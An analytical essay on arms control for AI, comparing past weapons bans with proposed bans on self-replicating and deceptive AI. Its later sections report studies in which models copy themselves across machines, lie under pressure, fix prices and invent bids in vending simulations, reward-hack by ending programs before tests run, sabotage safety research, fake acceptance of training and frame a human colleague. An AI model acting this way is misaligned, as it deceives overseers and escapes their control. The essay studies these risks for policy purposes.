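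A historian can always explain a failed ban by deciding afterward that the weapon must have been valuable. That explanation is more convincing when governments said how valuable they thought the weapon was before anyone knew whether the ban would hold, as they did with biological weapons and landmines.

### One cheap ban, two opposite decisions

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His officials had concluded that the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the naval agreement was signed, and by then it required the United States to give up almost nothing it still wanted.

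The Soviet Union signed as well, then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons program. Much of it operated inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Russian government admitted to the program only in 1992.

Washington's behavior fits the explanation that states keep agreements when they lose little by complying, but Moscow's shows that one state's estimate of that loss doesn't predict another's. The two governments had access to much the same biology but reached opposite conclusions about its military use. Mistrust probably contributed too. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were also cheating. If other Soviet officials believed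 this, they may have expected to lose more by complying than the Americans did, because they would have been the only side complying.

The convention gave neither side a good way to find out whether the other was complying. It has no formal inspection system, and a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a parallel for AI because compliance is hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth still count the convention among the more successful bans, which is fair as a description of most countries' behavior but would be little comfort to a government worried about one particular rival.

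The United States did not suffer much from being cheated, because its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. A state that gave up a form of AI would be less secure without a comparable deterrent.

### When the cost went up

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a better test, because some governments joined it and later left. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. Russia, the United States, China, India and Pakistan never joined. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, and the last exit, Poland's, took effect on February 20, 2026.

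Finland gave notice in July 2025 that it was leaving the Ottawa Convention, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* reports that Finland cited the deteriorating security situation. Lithuania planned to spend hundreds of millions of euros buying and producing mines. Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* reported in October 2026 that Finland was moving to restart production at home.

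Mines were no less horrible than before. Global Rift quotes the Landmine Monitor, which counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, more than in any year since 2020. Campaigners still made the humanitarian case, and Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned of the danger to civilians. But these governments now thought they might have to defend a border against Russia sooner than they had expected, and the treaty had never bound Russia. Keeping the ban now meant giving up a weapon they thought they might need.

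The burden of keeping the landmine ban may not fully explain the timing of the five withdrawals. They came close together, and each may have made the next less embarrassing. Scharre and Lamberth observed that successful arms agreements tend to make further ones easier, and the same could be true of exits. Still, all five countries are on NATO's eastern side, where the threat had grown most. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth called the ban largely successful but warned that some agreements succeed only until technology or politics changes. Three years later, the members that felt most exposed began to leave.

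These countries left legally, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required, so their neighbors knew in advance. Ukraine, already at war, announced instead that it had "suspended" the treaty, and Canada, the UN and legal experts replied that the treaty did not allow this. Inspectors, who can catch a state breaking a ban in secret, have no way to hold a state to a treaty that it has openly decided has become too risky. An AI agreement would face the same danger if a government came to believe that a forbidden system could decide a war.

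### Ships and models

The naval agreement avoided most of these problems, partly for reasons that have no equivalent in AI. It was between two navies and regulated the conduct of their own officers. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement between the United States and China partly because most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009 belonged to civilian agencies, and some of the others were fishing boats or cargo ships. In 2009, two cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have applied to them. Private companies build many of the most capable AI systems, so an agreement between governments would also have to cover many people who were not party to it.

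Pedrozo also thought that such an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's standing and might win it a larger share of the defense budget. The same rules could therefore disadvantage Washington more with one rival than with another. The two countries did sign a maritime agreement in 1998 that borrowed many of the 1972 provisions, but the United States avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

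A more serious difference is that conduct at sea is visible. When a jet flies low over a destroyer, the people it endangers see it and can bring photographs and radar tracks to the next review. When an AI system deceives its overseers, the people best placed to notice are the ones it has misled, and a rival government has much less access to the system. The naval attachés dealt with events that both sides knew had happened. An incident channel like the one the United States and China announced in 2026 could work in much the same way, but only after someone discovers that an AI system has misbehaved.

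Scharre and Lamberth found that states need some way to observe one another's compliance, though not always a formal one. Satellites were enough for counting missile silos. They thought formal inspection might be necessary for weapons that a state can develop in secret, and noted that such openness can reveal a country's weaknesses. The two AI prohibitions would probably need formal inspection, which would require states to give up some of the secrecy that Weinel had left alone.

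The 1972 agreement was also easy to keep because navies could carry it out by giving orders. It "relied on the self-control of ship commanders", according to a paper from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA). A captain ordered to stay clear of a carrier can do so the same day, and when the Americans protested in 1983, the Soviet Navy called off its ships. A minister cannot make an AI model honest by issuing an order. Engineers have to train it to be honest and then find out whether they have succeeded. They may wrongly believe they have, so a government could break the deception clause while sincerely trying to keep it.

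In the early twentieth century, states agreed to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and at first some of them held back. The limits broke down in wartime partly because crews found them very hard to follow, given how submarines and aircraft fought. Scharre and Lamberth therefore treat the ability to comply as a condition for success separate from a government's willingness to comply. Autonomous replication is somewhat closer to the Incidents at Sea case than deception is, since people can at least order limits on a model's access to other computers. But those limits must still hold against a system that may be able to find a way around them.

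In the naval rivalry, the closest equivalent to a deceptive AI model was probably the submarine, which is built to avoid detection. The 1972 agreement did not regulate encounters between submarines.

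## What a state gives up without autonomous replication

A government that holds a model's weights can order as many copies as its chips will run, so the model doesn't need to be able to spread by itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. The replication clause would not restrict this kind of copying, because the operator orders it.

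Hardware limits how many copies of a model can run, and a model that copies itself onto a server its owner already controls gives the owner no more hardware. The extra copy may even displace work that someone wanted done. By this argument, G, the gain from violating the agreement, is zero or slightly negative.

But the argument covers only machines the state controls. A model that spread by itself across other people's machines might work as a cyber weapon without a link to its operator, or keep a foothold in an opponent's networks. It might also survive the destruction of its owner's data centers, or use computing power its owner could not otherwise get. How much a state would lose by forgoing these uses depends on how well a permitted tool could do the same job.

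### Two worms that spread too far

States already have self-copying software that doesn't use AI. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help, and at least two governments have probably used worms as weapons.

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to carry its instructions and spread by itself, partly on USB sticks. Stuxnet is the best historical case for a weapon that needs no link to its operator.

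The worm also spread well beyond the plant. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 percent of them outside Iran. Few of their owners suffered any damage, because the worm sabotaged only equipment set up like the equipment at Natanz. Its makers had also programmed it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. But a security firm in Belarus found it on an Iranian customer's computer, and experts around the world then analyzed it. This exposed the operation, and the worm's makers could no longer count on using four Windows flaws it had exploited.

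NotPetya did far more harm. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid the worm in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had spread through the networks of multinational companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. Two American companies, FedEx and the drugmaker Merck, lost about $400 million and $870 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The worm also reached Russian companies, including the state-controlled oil producer Rosneft. It spread partly by using a tool that the U.S. National Security Agency had developed and that someone had leaked online two months earlier.

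Governments say they want to avoid cyberweapons that spread out of control. The U.S. Defense Department's law-of-war manual treats a destructive virus that spreads uncontrollably through civilian networks as an unlawful weapon. Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive operations, published principles in 2023 requiring those operations to be accountable, precise and calibrated. Any government would describe its own weapons this way, so the limits built into Stuxnet are better evidence, because its makers never expected to discuss the weapon in public.

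Russia is the exception. The Russian officers behind NotPetya released it without limits like those in Stuxnet, though nobody outside their government knows whether they meant it to leave Ukraine. The United States later imposed sanctions and indicted six officers, a mild penalty for $10 billion of damage. A government that cares little about bystanders loses less when a weapon escapes, so it would give up more by accepting the prohibition.

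### What a model would add to a worm

Zhou and Freeman (2026), both at Anthropic, point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that an AI model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware cannot do. A fairly small model got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz before they started, but a model that could investigate a network from inside might need much less advance knowledge.

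A state with a link to the target can get most of this benefit legally by keeping the model on its own servers and directing conventional tools from there. The prohibition makes a difference only when there is no link and the target network has machines powerful enough to run a model. Natanz had no link, but the industrial controllers for its centrifuges could not have run a large language model.

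Self-replicating AI models are also handicapped by their size. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly notes that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be conspicuous. That is some 200,000 times the size of Stuxnet, which was about half a megabyte. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable.

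A self-copying model is poorly suited to staying in an opponent's networks, where the aim is to go unnoticed. States can already do this without one. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group they call Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Its hackers mostly used stolen credentials and software already on the networks, which left little for defenders to find.

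Before a war, a state worried about its data centers can store a model's weights in many places and give officers standing orders to start copies if the main sites are destroyed. Autonomous replication would help only if nobody was left to carry out those orders. Even then, the state would be releasing a model that, as Zhou and Freeman point out, has no central off switch. If the government later signed a ceasefire, it could not recall the model and would have to track down the copies.

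Computing power from other people's household devices is worth less than it sounds. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that Anthropic's researchers ran a version of Gemma 4, a small Google model, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model worked, but slowly. At 15 boxes per copy, 30,000 copies would need 450,000 boxes, which a government could buy for about $25 million. The supply of vulnerable devices would also shrink if owners secured them better, as Anthropic recommended, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

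Chips in data centers are more valuable targets, particularly for a state that cannot buy enough of them because of export controls. But their owners are much more likely than a household to notice that someone else is using them.

A model on cheap devices would not spread quickly either. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. At three days per doubling, a model starting on one device would need about two months to reach a million, whereas NotPetya crippled companies around the world in an afternoon.

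This leaves a narrow military use, in attacks on isolated networks that contain powerful computers and that the attacker knows little about. Such networks may become more common as armed forces install AI of their own. The prohibition may not even cover that use, depending on what counts as approval. A general who releases a self-copying model has approved the operation, though not each new copy. If that one order counts as approval, the state gives up almost nothing, but a million copies could then spread with nobody watching, which is the danger the rule is meant to prevent. The question would matter less for a state that accepted the whole IDAIS list, because a separate red line forbids AI systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves.

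### How close models are

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to replicate, including obtaining its own weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing itself on new machines and staying there. The best of seven leading models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 tests, and on nine when given the hardest versions. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

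The best success rate on 11 of the 20 tests rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by the summer of 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still thought models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests were simplified, and models did worst at the later stages, installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. A model also has to get through every stage without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

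Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, has since tested the whole sequence. In 2026 it had models break into deliberately vulnerable computers. A version of Qwen, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, set up a working copy of itself in 33 percent of attempts, according to tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*. In one run, a Qwen model spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in less than three hours after a single instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, but it was installing Qwen rather than itself because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

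In October 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objected that the researchers' own software had started the models and told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The first objection is a good argument against inferring that models are about to escape on their own. It matters much less for a state's decision, because a state that wanted a self-spreading weapon would tell it to spread. The missing login matters in both cases. Armed forces protect their networks, and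 neither Palisade nor Anthropic has shown that a model can copy itself through serious defenses.

The tests also show a drawback of the Beijing wording, which prohibits the ability to replicate as well as the act. Any competent systems administrator has many of the skills in RepliBench, such as opening an account with a cloud provider and installing software on a new server. A model trained until it could no longer do these things would be far less useful to a ministry that wanted help running its computers. Under a ban on the act alone, engineers could leave the skills intact and restrict the model's access to other machines. The estimate that a state would give up almost nothing is therefore reasonable only for a ban on the act, or for a ban on ability that judges the model with those restrictions in place.

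Models that anyone can download also reduce what a state risks by complying. If a rival cheated, the state could within days obtain a model able to replicate, so it would not stay behind for long. In the two-state model, this lowers R, the harm from complying alone, and makes compliance easier to justify. But inspectors would have little to find, because a violator would need to build hardly anything.

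### The other half of the clause

The Beijing clause applies to systems that copy *or improve* themselves, and forgoing self-improvement would take away something that AI companies already value highly. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work (AL3 or above).

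Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and partly relied on AI to rate the AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. The share of tasks Claude leads is also weak evidence of how much faster the research goes, since those tasks may be the easy ones.

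METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence on speed. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

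These numbers give a rough estimate of what a state would lose by giving up all of AI's help with AI research. If research runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, research without that help would run at about 1.2 times the old rate. In a year, the state would fall behind an otherwise equal rival by nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. The gap would be about four months with the estimate of 1.4, one month with the lowest estimate of 1.1, and eighteen months with the highest of 2.9. Over most of this range, the state would lose much more than it would by forgoing self-copying models.

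The Beijing clause would still allow at least some of that help. Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. At AL4, a person assigns and supervises the work, which a lenient inspector could accept as human approval and assistance. The clause would then have allowed all of Anthropic's measured work in August 2026. A strict inspector might object to the 26 percent that Claude led.

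### Approval at each step

The cost of requiring human approval depends on what counts as a step. The table uses Anthropic's published figures. Its staffing estimates assume that a reviewer spends ten seconds on a decision or ten minutes on a transcript (a record of an agent's work).

| What a person must approve | How many there were | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision by a research or engineering agent | More than 1 billion in August 2026 | About 17,000 |
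| Every transcript that the monitoring software flags | About 100,000 a week | About 400 |
| Only the most serious flagged cases | About 50 a week | One |
| Every newly trained internal model | Three between July and October 2026 | A small committee |

In practice, Anthropic's staff see only the 50 or so most serious cases each week. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. These automated checks may well catch more than tired reviewers with ten seconds per decision would, but they would not satisfy a treaty that required human approval of every decision, and such a treaty would end this way of doing research.

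A state would give up very little by comparison if it required approval of every new model, and this requirement fits the part of the clause about successor systems. But the approval might not mean anything, because a committee could sign off on a model each month while understanding less and less of how other models had built it. To make an informed decision, its members would need evidence from earlier in the process, which takes time to collect.

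That time takes up a larger share of a project as AI improves. By June 2026, human review of code was already holding up work at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that don't come to dominate the total time. Suppose a project needs 90 days of research and 10 days of human review. If AI doubles the speed of the research, the project takes 55 days with review and 45 without, so review adds 22 percent. If AI makes the research 20 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days with review and 4.5 without, so review more than triples its length.

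A limit on self-improvement could therefore begin as an assurance game and become a prisoner's dilemma a few years later, even if its wording stayed the same. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further, and some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

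Other governments would find it hard to check any of this. Before the assessment came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". An inspector checking whether people had really approved each improvement would need much of the same material, and a government would have at least as much reason as Anthropic to keep it from a rival.

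## What a state gives up without deceptive AI

Governments have found far more uses for deception than for software that copies itself. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group in southeast England, gave it dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and had double agents report on it to Berlin. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the real invasion. Allied commanders knew which armies existed, and the plan would have been useless otherwise. A government that used AI for the same purpose would also want a system that fooled the enemy but reported accurately to its own side.

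The law of war permits such tricks. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means gaining his trust through a false claim to legal protection, such as a pretended surrender. An AI system that imitated the radio chatter of a nonexistent division would be carrying out a ruse. It would be perfidy if the system faked a surrender so that troops could ambush the soldiers who came to accept it, and a state that promised not to build a system for that purpose would not give up any lawful tactic.

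States also deceive each other in peacetime. Intelligence officers work under false identities, and diplomats hide the terms they would settle for. Khrushchev boasted in the late 1950s that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had very few that could reach the United States. In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that the American military had created AIDS. Some of these acts break the laws of the country they target.

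A ban on AI that deceives its overseers would still allow all these uses of deception. A wider ban on any AI that deceives would prohibit even software that helps a decoy drone pass for a bomber. The state could still deceive with people and conventional tools, so what it gives up under the wider ban depends on how much AI would add.

### Experiments in which deception paid

Meta's CICERO, announced in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and often betray them. It played 40 games anonymously online and scored more than twice the human average. Its designers had tied its messages to the moves it was planning, and they called it largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues later found that it had, for instance, agreed with Germany on a move against England and then promised to defend England. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 tested AI agents in 134 text adventure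 games and counted their lies and other misdeeds. Training agents only to score points tended to make them behave worse. The researchers could make the agents behave better, but the agents then usually scored somewhat lower.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, each wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by an OpenAI model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

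The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 percent. The last two columns give the share of messages in which another OpenAI model detected misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | False before training | False after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
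| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods El and Zou measured were too rare to explain most of the gains from training, though the relative increases they emphasize, such as a 189 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, look alarming. Llama's training added a false claim to about one sales pitch in 300. Even if each of those claims had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only about a twentieth of the improvement. On social media, Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that doesn't show that lying improved the pitches.

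*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of lying. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement about it before and after. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when using this strategy and 78 percent otherwise. The researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive technique could move opinion by 15.9 points, with almost 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

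To test whether false claims make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to make things up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims did not make models more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the number of claims. They concluded that the inaccuracy of the more persuasive models was probably a byproduct. A model that has to produce 25 checkable claims in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones.

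The test was mild, since the model told to lie did not lie much more than before. Neither experiment varied whether people were lied to about who was speaking, which is the central lie in most covert influence operations. Still, a state that used AI to argue its case openly would probably lose little by making it stick to the truth. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that the AI would still be very persuasive.

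Lying ought to be more directly profitable in bargaining. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices and haggling with suppliers. The main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in February 2026, compared with $5,478.16 for Google's Gemini 3. In a version with several competing machines, Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel and sent its rivals to expensive suppliers, Futurism reported.

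Its successor, Opus 4.8, gave up everything but some price-fixing and earned less. Honesty might explain the lower earnings, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers another explanation. At its highest setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and may have lost track of its business. The next model Andon Labs tested, Claude Fable 5, went back to deceptive bargaining. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it told a supplier about a competing quote that did not exist, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Even so, the tracking site Distill Intelligence describes Fable 5's Vending-Bench result as an underperformance.

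Claude Opus 5 won a simulated vending contest against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, finishing with an average of $11,182 after inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 agreements with rivals. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost even though it cheated too. It proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

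These models differ in more than honesty, so their scores can't show how much lying helps. A better test would run the same model with and without instructions to tell the truth. The simulation also ends after a year, whereas governments deal with the same rivals for decades and are harmed by a reputation for breaking agreements. Finally, the models lied without being told to. A foreign ministry might want a model that bluffs on instruction, but it is unlikely to want one that breaks the ministry's agreements on its own initiative.

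### How readily models lie already

A state that wanted an AI system to mislead an opponent might not have to train it to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 prompts that pressure a model to say something false, for example in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believed. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted a belief the model held consistently, so honest mistakes did not count.

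Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27 percent of cases, and xAI's Grok 2 lied most, in 63 percent. The models also often gave evasive answers, so none was plainly honest more than 46 percent of the time.

The overall MASK score combines prompts where the model lies to its user with prompts where it writes something the user could use to mislead someone else. A ban on deceiving overseers treats these very differently. If a treaty required every model to reach a minimum MASK score, it would penalize a military model for writing a cover story on orders, and a model could meet the minimum while still sometimes lying to its operators.

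Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models of different sizes. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also tended to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 with honesty). The scoring may explain part of this, because under the MASK rules a model with no consistent belief about a question cannot lie about it, which helps small models that know little. The result is still a good reason not to expect models to become more honest just because they become more capable. The more recent Vending-Bench results show no steady improvement either, since Claude became more honest with Opus 4.8 and less honest afterward.

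### How narrow training spreads

Prompting alone may not make a model deceptive enough to fool a professional intelligence service, so a state might train the model to deceive. That training risks teaching it something broader than its trainers intended.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The answers never mentioned the flaw, and the users had not asked for one. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as how to make money quickly. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20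 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. That copy behaved normally on the same questions, so the flawed code could not have been the whole cause. The researchers suggested that a model learns to act like someone with bad intentions when it is trained to harm an unsuspecting user, but not when it is trained to do what a teacher asks.

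Training a model to lie can have a similar effect even when the lies are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five groups from slightly wrong to absurd. After training on the mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time for the mildest group and more than 60 percent for the worst. It still preferred the true answers when it had to choose from a list, so it had apparently learned to say things it did not believe.

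The same researchers then trained the model on single false claims about recent events. Some training examples came from a model instructed to assert the claim and never admit it was false. Others came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. The second kind produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, apparently because the model came to believe more of what it was saying. A state could try this with a cover story, but a model that believed the story might repeat it to its own commanders.

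Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the orders from the examples and trained the model only on the lies. A military trainer could leave the orders in, so their result is better evidence of the risks of careless training than of what authorized deception would do.

Narrow training can also make a model less honest on MASK itself. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on risky financial advice, and its honesty score fell from 56 to 46 percent. Adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised the score to 79 percent, but the model still gave misaligned answers to 24 percent of questions, down from 41 percent.

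This kind of spread can occur without anyone teaching deception on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a test instead of doing the task. They gave models information about possible hacks, either in prompts or in training documents, then trained them on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process that were open to those hacks. One hack was to end the program before the tests ran, so that the grader recorded a pass. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training while planning to resist it. A ban on deceiving overseers aims to prevent behavior like the last two.

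Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that most of their models learned to cheat but that broad misalignment was much less consistent. In the most misaligned runs where the prompt described the hacks, the average rate of misalignment over several tests was only 4 to 6 percent, though results varied widely between tests. One small model, acting as a trading assistant whose role would grow if a human colleague got into trouble with regulators, framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials.

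OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that misalignment spread only to a limited extent. Two models that had learned reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main measure, but one of them, a version of o3-mini, sabotaged oversight more often than before. A government that tested such a model only with general questions could miss the fault most relevant to a red line.

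### Giving permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack but did not develop most of the other bad behavior. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that it works because the prompt already accounts for the behavior, so training changes the model's general character less. The security class in Betley's experiment seems to have worked in the same way.

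*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently confirmed the effect. Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned in other ways. Copies given permission to cheat also learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned it. Golechha and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from inoculation, but acknowledged that their misalignment rates were too low and their error bars too wide to say much.

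A state that trains a model to deceive opponents is well placed to use this remedy, because it can truthfully tell the model that the deception is authorized. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that it should do so during the training. Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on some 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Briefing a model in general terms that military deception is legitimate might therefore give officials false confidence.

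The prompt also has to bring out the unwanted behavior in the model before training starts. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that prompts that do this more strongly protect better. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many prompts failed to bring out the behavior, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. A defense ministry that bought a commercial model might have to weaken the model's refusals first, which could cause other problems.

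The most troubling evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. During training, a prompt described it as a model that did this but was truthful and helpful about everything else. A state would want something close to this, a model that deceives the enemy but is otherwise truthful and helpful. The trained model behaved well without the prompt, but with it gave misaligned answers to 22 percent of unrelated questions if its training examples came from a different model, and to 12 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

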